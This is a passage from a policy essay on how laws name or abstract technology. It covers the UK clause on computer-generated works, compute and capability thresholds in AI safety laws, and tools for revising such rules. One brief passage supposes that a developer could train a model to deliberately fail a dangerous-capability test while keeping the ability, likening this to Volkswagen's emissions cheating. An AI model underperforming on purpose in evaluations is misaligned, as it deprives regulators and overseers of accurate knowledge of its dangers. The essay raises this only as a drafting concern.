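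The clause's wording covers generative AI, but it doesn't state the drafters' assumptions about cost and purpose, so judges have nothing in it to apply when a work is cheap to make and its maker needs no encouragement. Craig argues in *Technological neutrality* that a neutral copyright law should recalibrate rights as circumstances change rather than simply extend them into each new setting, but the clause has no mechanism for doing so.

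Parliament could have chosen narrower words. Ohm suggests ranking the possible descriptions of a technology from the most specific, such as a model number, to a general category, and choosing a term one or two steps above the most specific. His example is an FBI device for capturing internet traffic, which Congress once regulated by its model name. The table adds comparable terms for the other two laws.

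| Level | FBI device | British clause of 1988 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| One product | DCS-1000 | A particular weather-map program | GPT-4 |
| A type of product | Packet-capture device | Expert system | Large language model |
| A wider class | Surveillance software | Computer (the term chosen) | General-purpose AI model (the term used for the added duties) |
| Almost everything | Software | Machine | Software |

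A clause limited to "expert systems and forecasting programs" would probably not have covered image generators. Ministers would have had to ask Parliament for a new right in machine-made pictures and explain why anyone needed it. Meanwhile, ordinary copyright law would still have protected people who made creative choices. Narrow wording would have become outdated in a better way, for a clause that creates a property right, than the broad wording Parliament chose.

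### Infringement rules in Hong Kong and Britain

The Hong Kong Government also describes its copyright infringement provisions as "broad in coverage and technology-neutral", and says they can deal with AI output that copies a protected work. The British government took a similar position in its 2024 consultation, calling the framework for infringing outputs reasonably clear and apparently adequate. A broad rule can still be unclear, and Hong Kong has better evidence that its provisions are broad than that they are clear.

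A picture that reproduces a substantial part of a photograph can infringe under either law, whether a person or an AI system made it. This does not settle whether the user, the developer or both are liable. Some respondents in Hong Kong wanted the law to allocate liability, and complained that contracts tend to favour the owners of AI systems. The government replied that liability will depend on the facts and that contracts can help. But a contract between a user and a developer does not help the photographer, who has not signed it.

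The High Court applied the British rules to an AI model in November 2025, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on some of its photographs, was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into Britain. The court accepted that an imported "article" could be intangible, although in 1988 the word would have suggested a physical object. Getty still lost on this point because the model did not store or contain copies of its photographs. The neutral word was broad enough to cover the new technology, but the result depended on the details of how the model works. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal.

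Broad infringement rules also create demand for specific exceptions. A ban on copying in any form can cover the copies that developers make when they train a model, so Hong Kong plans an exception for "computational data analysis and processing", with conditions such as lawful access to the works. Copyright law has adapted to new media mostly through amendments. The UK government says the law "has grown to embrace" these media by protecting new types of work and granting new rights.

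### When to name the technology

General wording works best when the harm is the same whatever tool someone uses. A forged signature cheats the victim whether the forger used a pen or an AI system. General wording also suits areas where disputes regularly reach a court or an active regulator, which can keep clarifying what the words mean. If a gap in the law could leave people in danger, a drafter should accept that general wording may cover some cases it shouldn't.

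Naming a technology makes more sense when the technology itself creates the problem, as general-purpose models did for the AI Act. It also helps people who need to know their duties in advance and can't afford to litigate. Drafters should check what will happen when the name becomes outdated. If a sound general rule would still apply, as ordinary copyright law would in Britain, the specific rule can lapse without much harm.

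How broadly a rule should be worded also depends on what it does. When a surveillance power or a property right expands by accident, it gains defenders, such as the agency that uses the power or the company that owns the right, so there is a good case for drafting these rules narrowly and making their supporters ask for more. A protection for the public can usually be broader. The video privacy law shows a simple way to do this, by naming the familiar technology and adding "or similar".

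Whichever wording they choose, drafters can write their main assumption into the rule as a condition. If Congress in 1986 had given the government easier access to "abandoned" messages, instead of messages more than 180 days old, judges could have applied the rule sensibly to an inbox that someone reads every day. If the clause on computer-generated works had required substantial investment, as the database right does, it would have covered fewer works as they became cheaper to produce.

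## Setting a trigger by capability or computing power

The clauses on computer-generated works apply regardless of how capable the machine is. A safety law that broad would burden the makers of harmless software. A law limited to stated uses can fail to cover a model that people use for almost anything, as happened in the first draft of the EU's AI Act. Drafters therefore often tie safety duties to what a system can do, so that the duties begin at roughly the level of capability where the system becomes dangerous, whatever technique the developer used.

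A rule triggered by a capability needs a way to tell when a system has it. Drafters have used written descriptions, test scores, and measurable proxies such as the amount of computation used in training.

### Britain's self-driving test

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* describes the capability in words. Under section 1, a vehicle satisfies the "self-driving test" if its maker intends a feature to let it travel autonomously and the feature can do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if its own equipment controls its motion and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A car that steers itself along a motorway but needs the driver to watch the road therefore fails the test, however well it steers.

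The UK Parliament also made the test depend on where and in what circumstances the vehicle is meant to drive itself. A shuttle might pass for a fixed route through a business park but fail for a country lane in snow.

The difficult term is "safely", which the Act defines as travelling to "an acceptably safe standard". It defines "legally" as travelling with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The Secretary of State must decide what is acceptable, with particular regard to a published statement of safety principles. According to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes*, these principles must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. This is higher than the average driver's level of safety, since the average includes people who are drunk or drowsy.

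If a vehicle passes the test, the Secretary of State can authorise it. A named company is then responsible for how it drives, and the person in the driving seat has immunity from most driving offences while the self-driving feature is on. The test was not in force when the Act became law in May 2024. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole scheme in the second half of 2027.

A description in words works for cars because they do one job, officials can examine each type before it goes on the road, and their driving can be compared with a human's. None of this is true of general-purpose AI models. The EU's AI Act still starts with a description, imposing extra duties on models with "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer would struggle to apply that definition to an unfinished model, so the Act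 also sets a numerical threshold.

### Compute thresholds in five laws

A compute threshold is a legal trigger set at a certain number of arithmetic operations used in training. The EU sets its threshold at 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) operations, while the American laws use 10²⁶, ten times as many.

| Law | Compute line | Other conditions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | More than 10²⁶ | A lower line of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked on 20 January 2025 |
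| EU AI Act, article 51 | More than 10²⁵ | No revenue condition; the Commission can also designate models below the line | Applies since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Most duties need annual revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Heaviest duties need annual revenue above $500 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
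| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ | Heaviest duties need annual revenue above $500 million | Signed in July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 |

President Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required developers to report on models above a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. No publicly known model had reached that threshold in 2023, so the order was aimed at the next generation. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), but states copied the threshold into their own laws. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law firm's summary, notes that the Illinois threshold mirrors the one in the revoked order. The threshold spread much as the British copyright clause did. It was available,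 and copying it kept the state laws consistent with each other.

The EU chose a lower threshold because it wanted to cover models that already existed. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the initial threshold of 10²⁵ was meant to capture the most advanced models. Crossing it creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model does not pose such risks, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

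California added a condition based on the developer's revenue. Anyone who trains a model above the threshold, or starts to, is a "frontier developer", but according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, most of the obligations apply only to those whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. An analysis for a committee of the California State Assembly lists the increase in this figure from $100 million to $500 million among changes made to address opposition. A start-up could therefore raise billions from investors, train one of the world's most capable models and escape most of the law because its revenue is still too low.

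As first signed, New York's RAISE Act covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train. It also covered smaller models trained on the outputs of those models, a process called distillation, if the distillation cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the legislature adopted California's definition of a covered model in 2026. That definition has no distillation clause. The legislature also replaced the spending test for large developers with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. These changes gave companies a single standard in both states but removed New York's only provision aimed at small,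 highly capable models.

### Working out which models are covered

Engineers estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then multiplying by six. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, then about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

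Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

This total is above the EU threshold and below the American one. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is nearly the same size, and the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that its training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer of a model between the two thresholds has systemic-risk duties to consider in Europe, but the model does not count as a frontier model in California. The 400-billion-parameter model would need about 42 trillion training tokens to cross the American threshold.

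A model with 30 billion parameters and the same tokens gives a much smaller figure:

6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 2.7 × 10²⁴

This is below both lines. The smaller model's developer would probably still have the EU AI Act's basic duties for general-purpose models, but not the extra ones for systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines treat 10²³ operations, together with an ability to generate language, images or video, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. A model may qualify below that figure or fail to qualify above it (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

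Now suppose the larger model wrote one trillion of the smaller one's 15 trillion training tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this adds 8 × 10²³ operations. The EU counts computation spent on generating training data, which brings the total to 3.5 × 10²⁴, still about a third of the threshold. The 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations used to train the larger model would probably not count, even though the smaller model learns from its output. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes more generally that distillation separates a deployed model's capabilities from the size of the original training run.

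The formula also counts only the parameters that a model uses for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. This was well below every threshold in the table, although the model competed with leading American ones when it came out.

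### Reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use

After a model has learned from text, developers improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives scores and adjusts its parameters to favour what scored well. The model has to write each attempt before learning from it, so this training takes up to eight operations per parameter for each token. If the 30-billion-parameter model wrote and learned from two trillion tokens of attempts, this would add 4.8 × 10²³ operations, or about 18 per cent, to its training computation. This might make the model far better at mathematics and programming.

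The state laws count this computation. California's total includes later fine-tuning and modifications, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* says the same of New York's. But the total treats all operations alike, while an operation spent on reinforcement learning may add more capability, at least in some subjects, than one spent processing more text. This difference may shrink if developers use more computation for reinforcement learning. In July 2025 the AI company xAI said it had run reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model at the scale of the original training.

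None of the five laws sets a threshold for the computation used to run a model after training. The 30-billion-parameter model takes about 6 × 10¹⁰ operations to generate each token. A user with a hard problem could run it on 100 approaches of 100,000 tokens each and keep the best result. That would take about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, a tiny fraction of what training took, and the result might be much better than one from a single quick attempt.

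The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that extra computation at the time of use threatens the whole approach, because it could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it. However, a model can stop improving as it gets more time, and Ord doubts that one at the level of GPT-4 could make good use of 100,000 times as much computation. Still, OpenAI has demonstrated its o3 model using 10,000 times as much computation as the small reasoning model o1-mini.

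Ord suggests a second threshold, perhaps at 10²⁴ operations, for models whose later training lets them benefit from long reasoning. This would cover the 30-billion-parameter model after its reinforcement learning, and R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3. Legislators would also have to define "benefit from long reasoning", so the numerical trigger would again depend on a description in words.

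*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* instead offers a formula, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and compute at the time of use. This is hard to apply because the user chooses the second quantity after release. A regulator could assume a standard amount, but would still have to choose the weights.

Another option is to regulate use directly. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting computation at the time of use. Commercial technology already supported fifteen of them, but none was adequate against a highly capable state operator. Most also depend on a cloud company or other platform, so they are less effective when people run a downloaded model on their own machines.

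### How many models cross each line

In April 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reported two public models above 10²⁶ operations and about 30 above 10²⁵. Epoch AI's own list, which ends in mid-2025, has 33 models at or above 10²⁵ and another 22 that might be. The largest is xAI's Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶.

Those counts are uncertain. Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. For many of the others, the developer had not published enough information, so Epoch inferred the training compute from test scores or from the company's hardware. When Epoch tried the test-score method on models whose compute it knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, the 400-billion-parameter model's compute could be anywhere from 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 7.9 × 10²⁵. Its legal position is the same across that range,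 but an error that large could change the legal position of a model estimated at 6 × 10²⁵.

Commentators disagree about whether the state laws cover any model. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that no current model meets California's threshold and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. Epoch's estimate of the computing power used to train Grok-3, a model released seven months before California passed the law, contradicts both claims. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, from July 2026, says a handful of models exceed the threshold. The true number may be higher, since developers rarely publish how much computing power they use. A trigger meant to be objective is less appealing if only the developer can tell whether a model has crossed it.

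Forecasters expect the number of models above these thresholds to grow quickly. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above the EU threshold and 81 above the American one. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Its cautious scenario, in which investment levels off, gave 61 for 2030, and its most aggressive one gave 528. A regulator that planned to examine each model closely would need to know which of these scenarios to hire for.

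Legislators could raise the threshold over time, or set it relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest would apply to about 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. That would be easier to administer, but a developer might not know whether its model was covered until it learned how much computing power a rival had used. And a model that can help someone attack a power grid does not become safer because another company has trained a bigger one. A relative threshold therefore suits duties that concern the unknown risks of the newest systems, while a fixed one makes more sense for a known danger.

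### How closely compute tracks capability

More computation does produce more capable models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale. They describe the relationship as

C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the training methods. As b rises, a developer needs less computation to reach the same capability.

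The central estimates are 0.168 for k and an increase in b of about 0.3 a year, which imply that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, better methods would offset the tenfold gap between the EU and American thresholds in only about a year and a quarter, and a 30-billion-parameter model could match the 400-billion-parameter one after about a year and a half. A compute threshold would have to fall rapidly to keep covering the same level of capability, but the growing number of models would push a regulator to raise it.

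The rate of efficiency improvement is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates from three families of Llama models range from almost no annual saving in compute to a factor of 50. One popular proposal is to set the threshold in "effective compute", which adjusts for these improvements, but the adjustment would introduce an error much larger than the gap between the existing thresholds.

Even among models released within a few months of each other, the one trained with more compute can be less capable. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, OpenAI's o4-mini scores 2.47 and its GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and thinks o4-mini probably took less than 10²⁵. So o4-mini was probably below the EU threshold despite scoring higher than GPT-4.5, which was well above it. The scale somewhat favours o4-mini because its tests emphasise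 mathematics and reasoning, which OpenAI trained the model for, but a regulator worried about hacking or weapons design has good reason to care about reasoning.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also reports that scores vary substantially among models with similar training compute, because developers treat their models so differently after the first stage of training. It therefore estimates the highest performance that models reach at each level of compute. That is probably the better way for a drafter to think about a threshold, because compute indicates more about how good a model could be, given current methods, than about how good it is.

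### A score on a test

A drafter could base the trigger on a test of the model's capabilities instead of using computing power as a proxy for them. But it is hard to choose a test that will still measure those capabilities well when the law takes effect.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that a system must work out without instructions. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and leading AI models scored under 1 per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for the company's models. ARC Prize verified the 100 per cent score, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

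If a legislature had passed a law in March with duties that began at a test score of 75 per cent, that threshold would have looked remote, but a model would have crossed it eight months later, before many statutes come into force. Whether the law covered GPT-6.2 Astra would depend on the test setup. Under the standard setup it would not be covered, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz reports at 79 per cent, would be. A law that uses a test score therefore has to specify the software around the model, the time allowed and the number of attempts. It also needs a replacement test, because once models score 100 per cent, the test no longer distinguishes stronger models from weaker ones.

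ARC-AGI-3 does not measure danger either, and was not designed to. A legal trigger would need a test of a harmful ability, such as breaking into computer networks. Developers would then have a reason to want their models to score badly. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less during the test. An AI developer could similarly train a model to fail a hacking test without removing its ability to hack.

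The United States chose a test-based trigger in June 2026. President Trump's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, directed agencies to develop a classified process to measure the cyber capabilities of AI models and to decide the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that determination. Developers of covered models can give the government access to them for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it as authority for a compulsory licence.

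Secrecy prevents developers from training their models on the questions, but it also prevents a company from working out for itself whether its model is covered, though it can ask. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) expects the process to operate as a classified intelligence function, without the public rulemaking a civilian regulator would use. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the order itself does not define a covered model, and that narrow criteria could leave gaps.

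CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that officials finalised the framework in August but that the White House had not released it by 10 September. It was still unpublished a month later, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the things outsiders could not say. Keeping the test questions classified is easy to defend, but there is much less reason to keep the public from knowing what kind of ability the test looks for and what follows from a high score.

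### A forecast as the trigger

Waiting for a test result may leave too little time to prepare. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model has to secure a file that already exists. Some rules therefore take effect when someone expects a model to develop a capability.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company either observes the acceleration or expects it. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed from current models. Five days earlier, METR, an independent evaluator with access to internal data, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because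 AI was helping with the research.

This is a company policy, so no regulator had to decide whether the forecast was right. The same trigger would be awkward in a statute because the developer has the best information but also bears the burden of declaring that the threshold has been met. A law that relied on its forecast would favour companies that avoid noticing that they have met the threshold. An outside evaluator helps only if others can see its evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying that publication could speed up other developers.

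A developer can forecast how much computation it will use better than it can forecast what its model will be able to do, because the computation is part of its plan. California's law covers a developer that has started training a model and intends to use enough computation to cross the threshold. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. A company knows how many chips it has reserved and for how long, and an inspector can check its records to see what it intended, but it has no comparable record of the model's future capabilities.

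### Why legislators still use compute

The best argument for a compute threshold is that a developer can apply it before training starts, while there is still time to arrange security, testing and staff. Calculating how much compute a training run will use takes almost no effort, whereas a serious test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack takes experts and time. Because large training runs are expensive, the threshold also leaves out nearly all universities and small firms without anyone having to examine their models.

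Most of the critics accept a limited role for compute thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers compute most useful as an initial measure for picking out models that need further evaluation. Ansari calls thresholds necessary but not sufficient. A threshold used as a first filter can acceptably include some harmless models, as long as the first duty is light, such as notifying a regulator or publishing a safety plan. Heavier duties, such as delaying a release, should depend on evidence about the particular model.

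A filter's mistakes are harder to correct when it misses a model, because nobody looks at that model again. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold, but the Commission has to learn about a model first. The three state laws have no equivalent in their definitions. If the 30-billion-parameter model turned out to be excellent at finding flaws in banking software, the Commission could bring it under the stricter rules, while California, New York and Illinois would have to treat it as an ordinary model.

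The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate large frontier developers instead of particular models or uses, mainly because governments and the public do not yet understand the risks and can learn more from how a company works than from examining one model at a time. This approach would cover a company's distilled models and the systems it uses only internally, as well as its large models. It would not cover a small firm that obtains a dangerous capability cheaply, which becomes more likely each year if the compute needed keeps falling. The states' revenue condition reflects part of this idea, but because a developer must also exceed the compute threshold, the condition can only exempt companies, not bring more under the law.

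## Providing for revision: review dates, delegated powers, guidance and repeal

A compute threshold can become outdated within a few years, so legislators who adopt one usually plan for changing it. By contrast, the British Act of 1988 doesn't require anyone to review its clause on computer-generated works, gives the clause no expiry date and leaves any change to a future Parliament. Ministers held both consultations on the clause voluntarily. More than 37 years passed between royal assent in November 1988 and the government's proposal of March 2026 to remove the clause.

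### A report with a deadline

In 2025 Parliament set a deadline for a report on a related subject, AI and copyright. Some members had tried to add rules on this to a data bill. The government rejected their amendments but agreed to publish a report and an economic assessment within nine months, according to the law firm Northridge Law. The duty to report became section 136 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

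Parliament passed the Act on 19 June 2025 (Wilkins, 2026, *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*). The government published its report on 18 March 2026, the last day of the nine months beginning with the day the Act passed.

Section 136, in *Part 7 Other provision about use of, or access to, data*, required ministers to consider four policy options on training AI models and to make proposals on technical standards, developers' access to data, disclosure, licensing and enforcement. Computer-generated works are not on the list. The UK government acknowledged that the Act did not require it to cover them, but covered them because they had been part of the same consultation.

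A duty to make proposals is also easy to satisfy. On licensing, the government proposed "not to intervene in the licensing market at this stage", which counts as a proposal under section 136. The duty applied only once, so the section does not require ministers to return to the subject.

Even so, the deadline made a difference. Hong Kong's government set no deadline for its guidelines on AI and copyright, and they still seem to be unpublished.

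### Five tools for revising a rule

A reporting duty is one of several ways to make a legislature revisit a rule. The table compares five tools drafters can include from the start.

| Tool and example | Who decides | Speed | Cost in certainty | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review clause: EU AI Act, article 112 | Commission reviews; Parliament and Council legislate | Review every one to four years, then a new law | Low | Review comes too early, or nobody acts on it |
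| Delegated power: EU AI Act, article 51(3) | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Months | Moderate, because a number can change while a developer is planning | Commission leaves the power unused |
| Regular recommendations: California, SB 53 | State agency advises; legislature decides | Yearly advice, then a new law | Low | Legislature ignores the advice |
| Expiry date: German copyright exception of 2003 | Legislature, which must act to keep the rule | Fixed in advance | High as the date approaches | Routine renewal, or an accidental lapse |
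| Guidance: Hong Kong's planned guidelines | Government | Weeks or months | Low, though a court may disagree | Guidance never appears, or settles nothing |

### Reviews and recommendations

Article 112 of the AI Act, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 112 Evaluation and review*, requires the European Commission to reconsider the lists of banned AI uses and high-risk uses (Annex III) every year. The Commission reports its findings to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments.

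The European Union has already added to its list of banned AI uses. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026. The regulation mentions the duty to keep the list under review, but it justifies the bans by the widespread use of such systems. Legislators might well have acted without a review clause, because the harm was obvious to the public.

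A less frequent review, due by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that, covers matters such as whether Annex III's list of high-risk uses needs new categories. When legislators chose that date, they expected the rules for those uses to have applied for two years by then. In 2026 they postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 but left the review date unchanged, so the Commission will have at most eight months of evidence. A drafter can avoid this by setting the first review a fixed time after the rule starts to apply.

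California's SB 53 gives a similar job to the state's Department of Technology, which must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, including that of a frontier model. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether a developer can tell, before training a model, that the law will cover it. Developers can rely on the existing definitions until the legislature changes them. Legislators may be reluctant to change the revenue condition in those definitions on technical advice, because it was partly a concession to the bill's opponents.

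### A threshold that nobody has moved

The EU can change its compute threshold without passing a new Act. Article 51(3), as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, including better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a rule it makes under a power the legislators have given it.

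The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. Either can revoke the power at any time, although rules already in force remain valid. The power lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically unless one of them objects.

The Commission has had this power for more than two years but does not appear to have used it to change the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief governments on its plans that September. In February 2026 an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported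 that by April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and national governments had asked for one.

The delay may be partly because changing the number would be as political as changing the law. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies.

The words "when necessary" allow the Commission to avoid deciding whether to change the threshold. Developers also face uncertainty, because one that plans a training run just below the threshold could find that a lower one applies by the time the model is ready. The legislators could have dealt with both problems by requiring the Commission to make a decision every year, publish its reasons even if it changes nothing, and give developers a year's notice of any change.

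### How the EU moved its own dates

The biggest revision of the AI Act so far used none of the tools in the table. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and companies expected to comply mainly by following technical standards. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended one of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Many national authorities were not ready either.

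The start date was in the Act itself and nobody had a delegated power to move it, so the EU needed another law. The Commission proposed one on 19 November 2025 as part of a larger package. Legislators separated the AI changes from the rest and hurried them through. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the new law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original start date. Eight months is quick for EU legislation, but companies spent that time unsure whether to prepare for the August date.

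The rules for the uses in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, on 2 August 2028. The Commission had proposed that the rules start a set time after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and on these dates at the latest. The legislators preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan around but could again arrive before the standards are ready. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the standards.

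The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels has only gained time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a delay does not fix. The European Union's stated problem was narrower. Standards and authorities were late, and more time is a reasonable response to that if the standards bodies use it.

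### Expiry dates

An expiry date puts the burden on whoever wants to keep a rule. In 2003 Germany introduced a copyright exception that let teachers and researchers share parts of works online with a limited group. Because publishers objected, the legislature made the exception expire at the end of 2006, but extended it three times and made it permanent in 2014. The repeated expiry dates gave publishers several chances to argue against the exception, but left universities unsure for more than a decade whether it would last.

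A temporary power in the EU's amending regulation of 2026 may expire too soon. It lets some organisations that already test products such as medical devices also assess the AI in them, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the rules for AI in those products start to apply, so no manufacturer will have to get an assessment while the power lasts. Manufacturers can ask for one early, however, and the organisations can apply for a permanent role.

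If Parliament had made the British clause expire after 20 years, ministers who wanted to renew it in 2008 would have had to find somebody who used it. But copyright lasts much longer than 20 years, so protection for existing works would have outlasted the clause, and Parliament would have faced the same questions that repeal raises now.

### Guidance

The Hong Kong Government preferred non-binding guidelines to amending its clause because it could review and update them faster as AI and the case law develop. That is a good reason when guidelines can explain court decisions, but Hong Kong has no known decision on its clause, so its guidelines would have to predict whom a judge would name as the author.

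Guidance is also less useful in copyright than in a field with a regulator. A safety regulator that publishes guidance will normally follow it when deciding whom to investigate. Copyright disputes are between private parties, and neither the judge nor a rival who copies a picture has to accept the government's opinion of who owns it.

The EU has also moved towards guidance. The original AI Act required the Commission to write a compulsory template for companies' plans to monitor high-risk systems after sale. The amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu replaces this with guidance and a template, which is voluntary according to the regulation's preamble. The EU's guidance has a deadline of 2 September 2027, whereas Hong Kong's guidelines have none.

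### Repealing section 9(3)

The UK government's report proposes removing the British clause. Suppose a game studio's software generated a landscape in 2020 with no human author. If the clause gives the landscape copyright, the 50-year term runs to the end of 2070. The report does not say what would happen to existing works like this one if Parliament repealed the clause from 1 January 2028.

If the repealing Act did not cover existing works, the studio would probably keep its copyright, because under the Interpretation Act 1978 a repeal does not normally affect rights already acquired. But several other provisions, including the 50-year term and the exclusion of moral rights, depend on the category of computer-generated works. If Parliament deleted those too, a court might have to decide when the studio's copyright expires, since a company has no date of death from which to measure the term.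 It is safer for the repealing Act to specify how existing works are treated.

Parliament could also end existing protection early. Otherwise, the last works protected under the clause, made in 2027, would stay in copyright until the end of 2077. Ending protection early would help the teacher who wants to reuse an AI-made diagram, but it would take property from its owners, and human rights law would probably require the government to justify that and perhaps to pay compensation.

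The Act of 1988 itself contains a compromise. Copyright in many unpublished works had lasted indefinitely, and Parliament replaced this with a fixed period ending in 2039. A similar rule could end copyright in existing computer-generated works after another ten years. This would affect few people, because the government has found little use of the clause, but they would be the ones who had relied on it most. Letting existing copyright run its full term is simpler and fairer to them.

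Works made close to the changeover need separate treatment. A long gap between the announcement and the repeal would give businesses time to adjust, but it would also encourage stockpiling. Someone could generate a billion pictures in December 2027 and claim copyright in all of them for 50 years. A transitional rule could prevent this by protecting only works made before the government introduced the repeal bill. In plain words, it might read:

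1. Section 9(3) does not apply to a work made on or after 1 January 2028.
2. A work made before the introduction of the repeal bill keeps any copyright it already had under section 9(3), with the same owner and end date, and still without moral rights.
3. For a work made between the introduction of the bill and 1 January 2028, any copyright under section 9(3) ends on 1 January 2028.
4. Anyone who claims copyright under rule 2 must prove when the work was made.
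5. Rule 2 does not protect anything that a computer adds to the work later.
6. Nobody breaks a contract signed before the introduction of the bill merely because the repeal prevents or ends copyright in a work.

The word "any" in rule 2 matters because it is uncertain whether the landscape has ever had copyright, since the clause conflicts with the originality requirement. A rule that said existing works "remain protected" could accidentally settle that question in the studio's favour.

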